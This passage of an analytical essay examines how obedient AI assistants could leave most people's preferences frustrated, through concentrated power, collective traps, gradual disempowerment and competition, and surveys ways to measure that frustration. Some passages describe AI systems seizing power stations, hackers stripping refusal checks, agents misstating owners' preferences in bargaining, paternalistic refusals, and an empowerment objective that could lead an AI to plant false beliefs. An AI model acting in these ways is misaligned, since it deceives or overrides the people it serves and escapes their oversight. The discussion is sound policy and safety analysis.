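Harm to bystanders doesn't by itself make frustration widespread. If an assistant gets one person a flat by taking it from another, the number of frustrated people stays the same. That number rises when each user's gain frustrates several bystanders, as when one manager's bookings leave nine colleagues without a room.

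### Obeying a few people whose aims most others reject

The imbalance is greatest when only a few people direct the most capable systems. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to focus on a single human operator, and warns that some people could use AI to impose their views on others. Yang and colleagues likewise mention that assistants might empower one group at another's expense and concentrate power among a few people.

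Suppose a president wants to cancel an election that 85% of people want to hold. The order needs the cooperation of 100 officials, such as police officers, clerks and broadcasters. Each has a 3% chance of refusing, independently of the others, and one refusal is enough to stop the plan. The chance that it succeeds is about 5%:

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$$

Now suppose AI systems do 90 of those jobs and always follow the president's intentions. Only ten people are left who might refuse, and the plan's chance of success rises to about 74%:

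$$0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$$

If the AI systems had been as unreliable as the officials, the chance would have stayed at 5%. So engineers who made the systems more obedient, perhaps to prevent accidents, would also have made it much easier to cancel the election.

The numbers are invented, and real refusals are rarely independent or decisive. Officials watch what their colleagues do, rulers replace those who refuse, and many officials have carried out terrible orders. But whatever the exact figures, as long as rulers need people who can refuse, replacing them with machines that can't will remove an obstacle to carrying out such orders.

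AI may also remove a reason to care what people want. Sharma and colleagues summarize an argument by Jan Kulveit and others that as AI displaces people from the economy and culture, people lose their ability to keep those systems in line with human values. A government that gets its revenue and army from machines has less need to keep its citizens reasonably content than one that depends on their taxes and military service. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell worry that states could use armed drones for mass killing, spreading fear and oppression among the people they target.

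One reply is that the president's opponents could have obedient systems too. Their assistants might organize protests, check official claims and help judges work faster. Obedience alone is therefore not to blame, since the outcome also depends on who has the most capable systems and who controls the computers they run on. This reply is less reassuring if the president's systems are far ahead, or if he can cut off everyone else's.

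As another response, Critch and Russell suggest developing formal ways for several parties to share control of a powerful system. For example, the president's AI systems might act only on orders that a court and a parliament had also approved. They would still be obedient, but to more people. Agreeing on the terms would be difficult. Critch and Russell note that a deal that looks good to both sides in advance may treat one of them badly over time, because the two sides may have agreed to it with different expectations about the future.

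### Why disobedient AI could be worse, and why some refusals could help

Disobedient AI is still dangerous. If the president gets his way, at least he and his supporters are satisfied, and his systems might later obey a better president. An AI system that seized power stations and farmland for its own project could leave everyone frustrated, with no prospect of a better leader taking control of it. Obedient systems can also become uncontrollable, as in Critch and Russell's story of automated companies that people can no longer shut down.

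Obedience can be necessary for a good outcome, even when it isn't enough, because many remedies for preference frustration would fail if AI systems disobeyed. For example, a cap on rental applications works only if assistants comply with it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* describes the ability to follow instructions and intentions as a possible stepping stone towards alignment with a whole society's values.

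Still, perfect obedience to users seems a poor aim. If the president's 90 AI systems refused to help cancel an election, his plan would fail. Gabriel and colleagues argue that, at a minimum, users should not be free to use AI systems against other people however they like. Sharma and colleagues seem to agree. They excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, reasoning that a model should not empower harmful aims.

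A system that refuses a request departs from its user's intentions, but it isn't necessarily out of control. The president could still switch it off, though he would then have to find 90 people to do the work, which was his original obstacle. A system that refuses his request is very different from one that arrests him on its own initiative.

Refusals have weaknesses, though. A hundred officials would each decide separately whether to refuse an order, whereas 90 copies of one AI model will probably all refuse or all comply, so a president who gets the model altered removes every refusal at once. Critch and Russell discuss a similar problem with a tool that describes photographs but refuses if a person appears in them. A hacker could take the program apart and skip the check. Cryptographers have developed ways to scramble a program so that nobody could remove the check, but these were too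 inefficient for practical use when Critch and Russell wrote in 2023.

Refusing can also frustrate the people it is meant to protect. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI system that replaces a user's value judgements with its own may disempower that user, even if it means well. If Paul's assistant refuses to order soup, it treats him like a child. It could instead remind him about the salt and ask whether he still wants the soup.

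Protecting bystanders can also make an assistant less useful to its user. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander. In 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user did significantly worse at reaching goals. A company that sold such an assistant might lose customers to a competitor whose assistant served only the user.

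The hardest problem is who decides what the assistants refuse to do. If a developer alone decides this for billions of assistants, the developer becomes one of the few people whose aims matter. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* argues that people need to choose the principles collectively. The 80% might well vote for assistants that refuse to send a thousandth rental application, but someone would need to organize that vote first.

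### Who is responsible in each case

Critch and Russell classify large-scale harms from AI by asking who is accountable and what they intended. Their six types are:

- diffusion of responsibility, in which no one in particular is primarily responsible
- effects that are bigger than the creators expected
- effects that are worse than they expected
- wilful indifference, in which the creators don't care about the moral consequences
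- criminal weaponization
- state weaponization

One of their stories shows how a single product can move between types. A company releases a tool that suggests email replies, explains its suggestions, and learns from whether people send them. People send more of the replies when the explanations make them nervous about offending others, so the tool gradually makes its users anxious and secretive. The company didn't intend this, so the case at first falls under "worse than expected". If the company discovered the harm and continued because the tool was profitable, the case would become one of "wilful indifference".

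| How preferences go unmet | Likely type | Does it require AI that disobeys its users? |
|---|---|---|
| A request conflicts with the user's own lasting preferences | Worse than expected, or wilful indifference | No, though flattery often fails to do what the user meant |
| An assistant serves its user at a bystander's expense | Bigger or worse than expected, or wilful indifference | No |
| AI obeys a few people whose aims most others reject | Criminal or state weaponization | No, and better obedience makes it worse |
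| Many obedient assistants compete for their owners | Diffusion of responsibility | No, if real assistants can be as faithful as those in the story |
| An AI system pursues a goal of its own | Bigger or worse than expected | Yes |

The classification is least helpful when a few people frustrate most other people's preferences without breaking the law or running a state. A company might use its AI systems to buy most of the flats in a city and leave them empty as an investment. Wilful indifference is probably the closest type, but Critch and Russell's main remedies for it are industry standards and audits that reveal what a company's AI systems are doing. An audit of this company would find its systems doing what their owners intended.

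## How AI use that suits each person could leave most worse off

An audit of the obedient assistants wouldn't find anything wrong either, because each one only helps its owner and the harm comes from their combined effects. A hypothetical game with 101 players shows how this can happen.

### A game with 101 players

Each player owns an assistant and decides whether to let it compete without restraint for flats, school places and jobs. Competing gains the owner 3 points and costs each of the other 100 players 0.05 points. If *k* of the others compete, a player's score is

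$$\begin{aligned} 3 - 0.05k &\quad \text{if she competes} \\ -0.05k &\quad \text{if she doesn't} \end{aligned}$$

Competing is therefore worth 3 points to her whatever the others do. So everyone competes, and each player gains 3, loses 5 because the other 100 also compete, and ends at −2. A player who alone held back would end at −5. If nobody had competed, each would have 0, so all 101 owners would prefer that outcome, even though every assistant obeyed its owner.

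This is a large version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each do better by confessing, although both would do better if neither confessed. The harm is harder to see with more players because any one assistant takes so little from each person that nobody has much reason to complain about it, whereas a bystander who can't find a meeting room does. Together, these small losses come to 5 points, more than the 3 the owner gains.

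In general, if there are *N* players, competing gains the owner *b*, and it costs each other player *c*, there is a trap when

$$0 < b < (N-1)\,c$$

Changing the numbers can make the trap disappear:

| Version of the game | Score if everyone competes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 − 5 = −2 | Everyone competes, and all would prefer that nobody did |
| Each competitor costs the others only 0.02 | 3 − 2 = 1 | Everyone competes and is better off for it |
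| There are only 41 players | 3 − 2 = 1 | Everyone competes and is better off for it |
| Competing takes effort that costs the owner 4 | 3 − 4 − 5 = −6 | Nobody competes, and each has 0 |

The last version suggests how AI could create a trap where there was none. If a hundred good rental applications take a month of evenings to write, few people will write them. Once an assistant can write them without any effort from the applicant, the game becomes the same as the original one.

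Real people don't all gain the same amount. Suppose 20 of the 101 players have better assistants and gain 8 points from competing instead of 3. If everyone competes, those 20 end at 3 and the other 81 end at −2. This is roughly the split in the obedient-assistants case.

### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

The best measurement of such a trap comes from social media. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports 2023 experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. The students valued TikTok and Instagram when everyone else was using them, but on average would have preferred that the platforms not exist.

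The researchers asked each student to value three things. The first was leaving the platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The second was leaving when the other participants at the same university had also been offered money to leave. The third was having all the participants at the university leave, including the student. The students knew that the researchers might later make them a randomly chosen offer and hold them to their answers, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

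| Average answer of people who used the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they wanted for leaving when others had an offer too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

Economists usually measure a product's benefit as in the first row, which compares using TikTok with being the only one who doesn't. Both platforms look valuable by that measure. The third row compares using TikTok with being on a campus where no participant uses it, and by that comparison the average user is worse off.

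The TikTok figures can be compared with the scores in the game. An average user would pay $24 for everyone to leave, so having everyone on TikTok is worth −$24 to her, relative to having everyone off it. She would want to be paid $55 to leave alone, so being the only one off it is worth $55 less, or −$79.

| Situation | Score in the game | Value to the average TikTok user |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes part | 0 | $0 |
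| Everybody takes part | −2 | −$24 |
| Everybody except her takes part | −5 | −$79 |

TikTok differs from the game in that it is worth less when fewer people use it, whereas competing gains a player 3 points however many others do it. That could make the trap easier to escape, because each person who leaves reduces everyone else's reason to stay. But users still wanted $39 to leave when others had an offer too, so if some had left, the rest probably wouldn't all have followed.

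People who didn't use the platforms were even more eager to be rid of them. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy paper by Bursztyn and colleagues, reports that 83% of participants who didn't use TikTok and 56% of those who didn't use Instagram would pay something for everyone to leave the platform. Users who wanted a platform gone most often gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying (76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok).

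It is less clear that most users are trapped. By the payment measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferred everyone to leave. When asked directly whether they would rather live in a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. The payment measure concerned a month's break on one campus, which is a much smaller change than a world without the platform. That might explain why more TikTok users wanted the break, but not why fewer Instagram users did. Among all participants, including non-users, 57% preferred a world without TikTok and 58% a world without Instagram.

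To check whether the students simply disliked technology companies, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which people can use without caring whether their friends do. Only 5% wanted a world without those apps. Bursztyn and colleagues discuss other weaknesses in the 2024 manuscript of the main paper. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and women were overrepresented. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of the campus-wide shutdown happening at only about 45%, but those who considered it more likely were more eager for it, so the doubts probably made the trap look smaller than it was.

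College students also care unusually much about what other students are doing, and older people might worry less about missing out if they deleted Instagram. And $24 for four weeks is $6 a week, far less than the serious, lasting losses that would make widespread frustration a catastrophe. The experiment is strong evidence against treating use as proof of benefit, because it shows that people will use a product they would pay to abolish, but it doesn't show that AI assistants will have the same effect.

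There is some reason to worry that companies selling AI assistants might make life worse for people who don't have one. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can sell more of a product this way. Their example is the iPhone, which uses green bubbles in chats with Android phones, so others can see who lacks an iPhone. A company that sells AI assistants would similarly profit if people without one kept losing flats to people who had one.

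### Competition that wears values away

Students who wanted to leave TikTok stayed because others stayed. Companies and states can face the same pressure with much more at stake. In *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, starts from the familiar worry that companies racing to build AI will neglect safety. He argues that safety is only one example, because strong competition gives an organization a reason to sacrifice anything people value that makes the organization less competitive. He calls this "value erosion" and suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality.

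Appeals to competition can also discourage reform. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a hearing in Congress show that he planned to answer any proposal to break up Facebook by saying that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies (Dafoe, 2022). A state considering a cap on rental applications would hear much the same argument.

Dafoe said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that opting out may not last, because once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others must adopt it or risk losing their resources to that group. A group that doesn't adopt it is in the position of the player who holds back alone and ends at −5.

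A high degree of competition can increase the risks of racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, according to a model described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The model assumes that companies see enormous value in being first and that unsafe development might be catastrophic.

Competition doesn't always erode what people value. Car makers advertise safety because buyers will pay for it. Those buyers benefit from the safety themselves, whereas a family that buys a more aggressive assistant gets the flat and leaves other families worse off. So competition is most likely to cause frustration when most of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

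Another objection is that people have become freer and richer over two centuries of fierce economic and military competition. Dafoe replies that this may be because industrial machinery made human labour more productive and states came to need educated, supportive citizens. Earlier revolutions, such as the invention of farming, did not clearly improve people's lives. If AI replaces workers instead of making them more productive, and governments no longer need their citizens' support, the trend could reverse.

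### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop this argument for the economy, culture and the state. They claim that these systems give people much of what they want partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, boycotting companies or going on strike, and partly because the systems depend on people to work, buy things, pay taxes and obey the law. We tend to overlook this dependence because every society so far has had it.

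The economy is the simplest case. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers' pay has made up about 60% of national income for more than a century. Companies grow and roast coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most people can pay because they can do useful work. If AI does that work instead, workers will receive less of the money, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want. A company that insists on human workers and managers will probably lose business to one that uses AI.

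Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of the problem. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever, through investments or state payments, but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is closer to the obedient-assistants case, since output is high and most people's lives may look comfortable.

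The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write stories, recommend them and talk about them. If they become the main audience as well as the main authors, a harmful ideology could spread without healthy human followers. People might also find it hard to stay out of a culture that depends on AI because, as with TikTok, someone who refused to use it would miss much of what others were talking about.

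A "rentier state", which gets much of its income from a resource such as oil, is a partial precedent for a state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes and service. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a future state that lives on AI profits. Suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 coins of revenue from taxing workers, and an unpopular housing policy would drive a tenth of them to emigrate. The government would lose 8 coins, so it would save money by adopting a better policy that costs 5, even if it doesn't care about anyone's happiness. If AI profits provided 80 coins and workers only 20, the same emigration would cost the government 2 coins, and it would save money by keeping the unpopular policy.

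Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct one another. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, for instance, the problem would move to the state. Citizens who once paid for the government would depend on it for their income, which would give it power over them. The companies could also spend some of their profits on influencing politicians and public opinion.

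This drift can continue even while each AI system pursues the goals its operators gave it, as the assistants do in the game. People in the game keep whatever power they had to change the rules, but gradual disempowerment would take some of that power away, so the chance of reform could fall from one decade to the next. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could become permanent and amount to an existential catastrophe. Whether it would also count as a loss of control depends on whether "control" means control over AI systems or over outcomes.

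The weakest step in the argument is the claim that states will stop serving people once they no longer need their labour. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies spend heavily on pensions, partly because retired people vote. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections may survive while politicians rely on AI systems for advice, and that a government with machine police would risk less by weakening citizens' rights. Pensioners also have working relatives, and workers expect to retire one day, so the example doesn't show how a state would treat a population in which almost nobody works. Still, it suggests that votes can protect people who have little economic power, at least while elections decide who governs.

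### Resistance and law

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks scenarios like this one portray people as too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, as well as Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating risks, for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that real societies also produce feedback that slows a harmful change, because people notice what is happening, get angry and organize.

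Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier workers. He also expects different regions to take different paths. The European Union has stricter rules and more job protection than the United States, while China's government keeps tight control over companies and public debate.

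The criticism is fair as a point about prediction. People have fought back in most periods of rapid change, and a scenario in which billions lose influence with hardly any resistance leaves this out. But resistance doesn't always succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The writers' strike could put pressure on studios because the studios needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that need. If they are right, people should bargain for protections while their labour is still valuable.

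If one region adopted the caps and lotteries, everyone else could see how they worked, and the 80% would no longer have to guess. But the region's residents might lose jobs and customers to other regions in the meantime.

Laws have worked better than revolts. In Britain, rival railway companies laid tracks of different widths until the Gauge Act of 1846 set a standard. But that problem was fairly easy to solve, because once a standard exists, a railway company gains little by using a different width from its neighbours. In the game, each player still gains 3 points by breaking an agreement, so somebody has to keep enforcing it.

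A fee is one way to do this. In the version where 20 players gain 8 points from competing and 81 gain 3, the government could charge 5 points for unrestrained competition, equal to the harm one competitor does to the others, and share the proceeds equally. The 81 would stop competing because the fee exceeds their gain, and the 20 would carry on.

| | Everyone competes, no fee | Fee of 5, proceeds shared |
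|---|---|---|
| Each of the 81 | 3 − 5 = −2 | −1 + 0.99 = −0.01 |
| Each of the 20 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 8 − 0.95 − 5 + 0.99 = 3.04 |

Everyone is better off, including the people who pay the fee. This result depends on the government knowing how much harm a competitor does, and a real fee would leave some people worse off. Still, it shows that ending a trap doesn't require banning the activity. Bursztyn and colleagues discuss taxes on social media but think their evidence favours the narrower measure of restricting features that make people afraid of being left out.

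People can sometimes make such rules without a government. The political economist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that successfully managed shared fisheries and forests under their own rules. A fishery is much like the game, since each extra boat helps its owner and leaves fewer fish for everyone else. But neighbours who fish the same bay can usually see who is cheating, and cheating is much harder to see among billions of assistants in different countries.

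Agreements among states are the hardest to make, and the obedient-assistants case needs one. According to Dafoe, the parties usually must agree on what is unacceptable, be able to check on one another, and face penalties for cheating. He notes that states still can't agree to reduce the world's nuclear weapons to a few hundred, although everyone thinks nuclear war would be terrible. States did agree to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out most of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. It discouraged countries from staying out by restricting trade in those chemicals with any that refused to join. An agreement on assistants could use a similar restriction, such as barring unrestrained assistants from the housing and job markets of every member state.

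### Whether AI agents could bargain people out of the trap

AI makes it easier to compete, but it might also make it easier to agree to stop. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes this case in the essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. The essay builds on the work of the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were easy. A factory could pay its neighbours to accept some smoke, or they could pay it to use a filter. Such deals are rare because finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them takes too much time and money. Economists call these obstacles transaction costs.

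In the game, a player would give up competing for anything over 3 points, and the other 100 together would pay up to 5 to stop her. If each pays her 0.04, she gets 4 and everyone gains. If all 101 players make the same deal, each pays out 4 and receives 4, so they all end at 0. But that takes 10,100 payments. Each payment creates a joint gain of only 0.02 points, because it saves the payer 0.05 and covers 0.03 of what the recipient gives up by not competing. If arranging a payment costs more than 0.02, it isn't worth doing.

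AI agents could arrange such payments with almost no effort. In one of Krier's examples, a child has asthma, so the family's agent asks passing delivery trucks for a higher fee, and a truck's agent instantly decides whether to pay or take another street. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition within moments to bargain with a polluting factory. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a study of the economics of AI agents, also predicts that they will reduce transaction costs dramatically. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic than Krier, but they also list AI delegates and better tools for collective bargaining among their possible remedies.

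Even when bargaining is easy, people have an incentive to free-ride. The player in the game needs only 3 points to make up for not competing, so she will accept if 75 of the others give her 0.04 each. The remaining 25 would then benefit without giving anything, and everyone would like to be one of them. An agent that faithfully served its owner would therefore have a reason to pretend that the owner hardly minded the competition. The more faithful the agents are, the more of them may try this.

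Krier is aware that people will try to exploit the system, though he mainly discusses the opposite trick, in which a homeowner demands an absurd price to accept a new building. He suggests that neighbours could form a club that makes one joint offer, under rules that reward them for stating their true minimum. People who kept naming very high prices could pay a tax based on the price they claimed. The tax would discourage false claims, but collecting it from people who would rather not pay would require something like a government.

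Krier accepts that the state must enforce contracts and decide who starts with which rights. If assistants may send unlimited applications by default, tired tenants must pay others to hold back, whereas if nobody may send more than ten without permission, the keen applicants must pay. Either rule might end the contest, but the choice between them affects who gets richer. Wealth also affects what people agree to, since a poor tenant might sell her place in a queue because she needs cash this week. Krier would have agents vote on their owners' behalf, instead of bidding, on matters where people should have an equal say. School places seem to be one such matter.

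A reader commenting below the essay notes that some effort is useful because it shows how much a person wants something. Now that AI can write a tailored résumé in seconds, employers receive too many to tell who is keen. The reader says AI interviewers might help, but it isn't obvious who will win that arms race. Landlords in the obedient-assistants case face the same problem. One person with an assistant can start flooding them, but many people would have to agree to a bargain to stop it, so the contest is likely to begin before any bargain is reached.

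Agents would help least with disputes between states, where the obedient-assistants case most needs them. A court can enforce a contract between two tenants, but no court can reliably make a powerful state keep its promises. Krier discusses a similar problem within countries, where a government can always go back on a deal with its citizens, and hopes that public records of every bargain would make this more embarrassing. He thinks agents might one day help with disputes between states. They could certainly help draft an agreement and check who was keeping it, but the states would still have to want an agreement.

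### Full-stack alignment

Krier starts with individuals and lets institutions grow out of their bargains. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes redesigning AI systems, companies, markets and governments together to align them with what people value, because serving each operator faithfully isn't enough. The "stack" is the series of institutions between a person and the wider economy.

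They give three reasons why such institutions fail people. First, a person's aims get distorted as they pass from one level to the next. For example, someone wants closer friendships, but the recommender system records only how long she scrolls, the company counts her as a daily user, and investors look at quarterly revenue, which no longer reflects what she wanted. Second, people may never get to express a shared goal. Politicians argue about how to raise test scores, for instance, so parents who mainly want schools to produce creative or well-rounded citizens have no option to vote for. Third, laws take years or decades to change, while technology changes much faster.

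Their remedy is to give AI systems and institutions "thick models of value", which record why people want something and how it fits with their other commitments. A list of preferences shows only that a man chose work over his family last week. A thick model should help to distinguish ambition from pressure by his employer, and a lasting value from a passing craving. Edelman and colleagues apply the idea to five areas:

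- AI systems that look after a person's values
- agents that understand social norms
- negotiation systems that look for agreements from which everyone gains
- markets that take account of what people find meaningful
- democratic institutions that regulate faster

These ideas would help most with traps that persist because people don't know what others want, as in the town that never votes on its unpopular one-way system. Faster regulation would help too, since a cap on applications does little good if it comes ten years late.

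But the players in the game already know what they want. They all prefer 0 to −2, and each would still gain 3 by competing even if their values were described more fully. An agent that understood the norm of fairness might refuse to compete, but if it were the only one, its owner would end up with −5 and probably switch to a different agent. The negotiation systems and the democratic institutions could change this by producing a rule that binds everyone, so those two areas provide most of the protection against a collective trap.

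Institutions that can pass such a rule still need a reason to do so. A company seeking quarterly revenue may have little interest in measuring friendship, and a state that fears losing business may not want to be the first to adopt better rules. Edelman and colleagues call their approach "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. It offers a fuller account of what institutions should aim for than either Krier's bargaining or a simple cap, but institutions would have to adopt it despite the same competition that caused the problem.

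## How preference frustration could be measured

The obedient-assistants case assumes that 80% of people would prefer a different arrangement. In a real country, researchers would have to measure that share. Several existing instruments might help, but economists and political scientists designed most of them for other purposes.

### Observed choices and willingness to pay

Economists often measure how much people value a service by asking what payment they would accept to give it up. In 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used this method to estimate that generative AI was worth about $97 billion to American users in 2024.

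As the experiment with TikTok and Instagram showed, this method misses preferences about what everyone does. Its results also depend on how the question is asked. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research showing that people would pay far less to use social media than they would demand to stop using it. It also describes a study in which people were happier during a month without Facebook, yet still wanted a significant payment to stay off it for a second month.

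Prices also give more weight to the rich. A landlord might pay $500 to keep competition for flats, while a cleaner might pay only $20 to end it, even if the outcome matters far more to the cleaner.

### One service, three verdicts

Suppose 100 people use a new messaging service. Each would have to be paid $50 to quit while the others stayed, but would pay $20 to have the service disappear for everyone. Each rated their life 7 out of 10 before the service arrived and gives the same rating now.

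| Question | Each person's answer | Verdict on the service |
|---|---|---|
| What payment would you need to leave while everyone else stays? | $50 | A gain of $5,000 |
| What would you pay for it to vanish for everyone? | $20 | A loss of $2,000 |
| How good is your life, from 0 to 10? | 7, before and after | No change |

The first two answers follow the same pattern as the students' answers about TikTok and Instagram. The $50 is the right figure for predicting whether anyone will leave. But adding up a hundred of these answers is a mistake, because the last person to leave would be leaving an empty service.

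Adding up the $20 answers makes sense because they all compare the same two worlds, one with the service and one without it. If abolishing the service is feasible, all 100 users have an avoidably frustrated preference.

The rating of 7 reflects how people judge their lives as a whole, so it could miss a real loss of $20. Suppose doubling someone's income raises their rating by 0.3 points. Losing $20 from a monthly income of $3,000 would then lower it by about 0.003 points. If ratings typically vary by two points between people, a survey would need more than three million people in each round to detect the change. The rating could also stay at 7 because something else improved people's lives while the service made them worse, or because people now mean something different by 7.

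### The ladder from 0 to 10

In the best-known rating question, people are asked to imagine a ladder whose top step, 10, is the best possible life for them and whose bottom step, 0, is the worst. Researchers average the answers for each country. Income, health and freedom help explain why countries differ, but the World Happiness Report's rankings are based only on people's ratings of their own lives, as IISD's *Heavy Social Media Use Tanks Youths' Well-being* (2026) points out.

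The ladder can register harm even if nobody knows the cause. A tenant worn out by competing for flats may answer 5 instead of 6 without having heard of a cap on applications. But the ladder misses frustration that people don't feel or have stopped thinking about, and it can't show what they would rather have.

### Indices built from people's own priorities

A single rating leaves people to decide for themselves what to include. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot (2014), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, tried a more explicit method. They listed over a hundred aspects of well-being and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of hypothetical situations that differed in a few of them. The choices show how much of one aspect people would give up for another, and these trade-offs supply the weights for an index:

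$$\Delta W = \sum_j w_j\, \Delta a_j$$

Here Δ*a* is the change in how people rate an aspect of their lives, and *w* is its weight. Suppose people would give up two points of comfort for one point of control over their time. If AI assistants raise comfort by one point and lower control by one point, an unweighted average stays the same, but the index falls by 1.

Happiness and life satisfaction received high weights, but so did aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedom, which is good evidence that people don't care only about how satisfied they feel. The index misses anything not on its list. "The way my country allocates school places" would probably not be there unless a researcher had already thought of the problem. The choices are also hypothetical, and average weights can hide a minority with unusual priorities.

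Marc Fleurbaey and Koen Decancq are among the economists who have developed a different measure, called equivalent income. It converts everything people care about into money, using each person's own trade-offs:

$$(y_i^*,\, \bar{x}) \sim_i (y_i,\, x_i)$$

Person *i* has income *y* and lives in circumstances *x*, such as poor health. The equivalent income *y*\* is the income that would be just as good for them in reference circumstances, such as full health. The symbol ~ means that the person is indifferent between the two situations.

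The circumstances can include the arrangement people live under. Suppose the reference world has the caps and lotteries, and three tenants each earn $3,000 a month under the contest. Lena would give up $900 a month to live in the reference world, so her equivalent income is $2,100. Omar doesn't care either way, so his is $3,000. Viktor is good at the contest and would need another $400 a month to accept the caps, so his is $3,400. Lena's loss lowers her equivalent income even if she is the most cheerful of the three.

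Equivalent income is the best of these instruments for measuring how much a frustrated preference matters to someone, as long as they know what they are comparing. However, changing the reference level can change who looks worse off. Many people would also struggle to say how much income they would give up for a housing system they have never seen. The measure misses unhappiness unrelated to the circumstances researchers chose to include.

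### Agreement between opinion and policy

Another approach is to check whether governments do what most people want, without measuring well-being. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to US policy. For each one, they recorded whether the government made the change within four years. They estimated how much the result depended on the views of people with average incomes, people in the top tenth of incomes, and organized interest groups.

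The views of average citizens had almost no effect on policy after controlling for the other two groups. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time.

Critics have focused on the claim about influence. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%, a gap too small to suggest that the rich control policy. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical model underestimates ordinary people's influence because their views are so similar to those of the rich.

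Gilens and Page could answer that a majority has no real power if it wins only because the rich happen to agree with it. Like Anna, whose canteen happened to be serving soup, it gets what it wants without controlling the outcome. But the 43% figure matters more for measuring frustration than the dispute over its cause. If most people want a change and don't get it, they are frustrated whether wealthy donors blocked it or the constitution makes every change difficult.

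The method covers only proposals that pollsters thought to ask about. No pollster would have asked about a cap on assistants' applications before somebody proposed one. The method also counts a law as a success even if the law doesn't work.

### The power to reach varied goals

All the instruments so far depend on what people actually want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that doesn't need this information. They consider a wide range of goals that a person might have, and estimate the chance *C* that the person would attain each one if they pursued it, with a reduction for delay. With the settings they favour, the person's power in bits is

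$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^2$$

If a tenant can reliably get a home in any of four districts, her power is log<sub>2</sub> 4, or 2 bits. Suppose that once the assistants arrive, each attempt succeeds only half the time. The squared chances now sum to 4 × 0.5<sup>2</sup> = 1, so her power is log<sub>2</sub> 1, or 0 bits, the same as if she had one certain option. Because the chances are squared, a few reliable options count for more than many doubtful ones.

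Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores in a way that favours equality. In its simplest version, the formula is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-I_h}$$

where *h* stands for each person. Two people with 2 bits each get a combined score of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the score falls to about −0.09, although the total number of bits hasn't changed.

The measure is useful because nobody can raise it by persuading people to want less. But Heitzig and Potham explicitly require that adding a goal the person has no chance of attaining must not change the score. So if most tenants want the caps above all, but no single tenant can bring them about, that frustrated desire doesn't lower the score. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could also score what groups can achieve together. That variant would fit the obedient-assistants case much better.

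The measure is meant as an aim for AI systems, not as a statistic, and hasn't yet been tested on real populations. The paper that proposes it also concedes that a system pursuing this aim might give people false beliefs about one another if that made their goals easier to reach, so a high score doesn't rule out deception.

| Instrument | What it computes | Frustration it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to leave alone | The value of a product while others use it | Preferences about what everybody does |
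| Payment for a change that affects everyone | The value of one arrangement over another | Strong preferences of people with little money |
| Ladder | Average rating of life as a whole | Frustration that people don't feel |
| Index with preference weights | Weighted change in listed aspects of life | Anything not on the list |
| Equivalent income | Income adjusted for circumstances, by each person's own trade-offs | Circumstances that researchers leave out |
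| Agreement with policy | Share of popular proposals that governments adopt | Proposals that no pollster asks about |
| Power to reach goals | Effective number of attainable goals | Important goals that nobody can reach |

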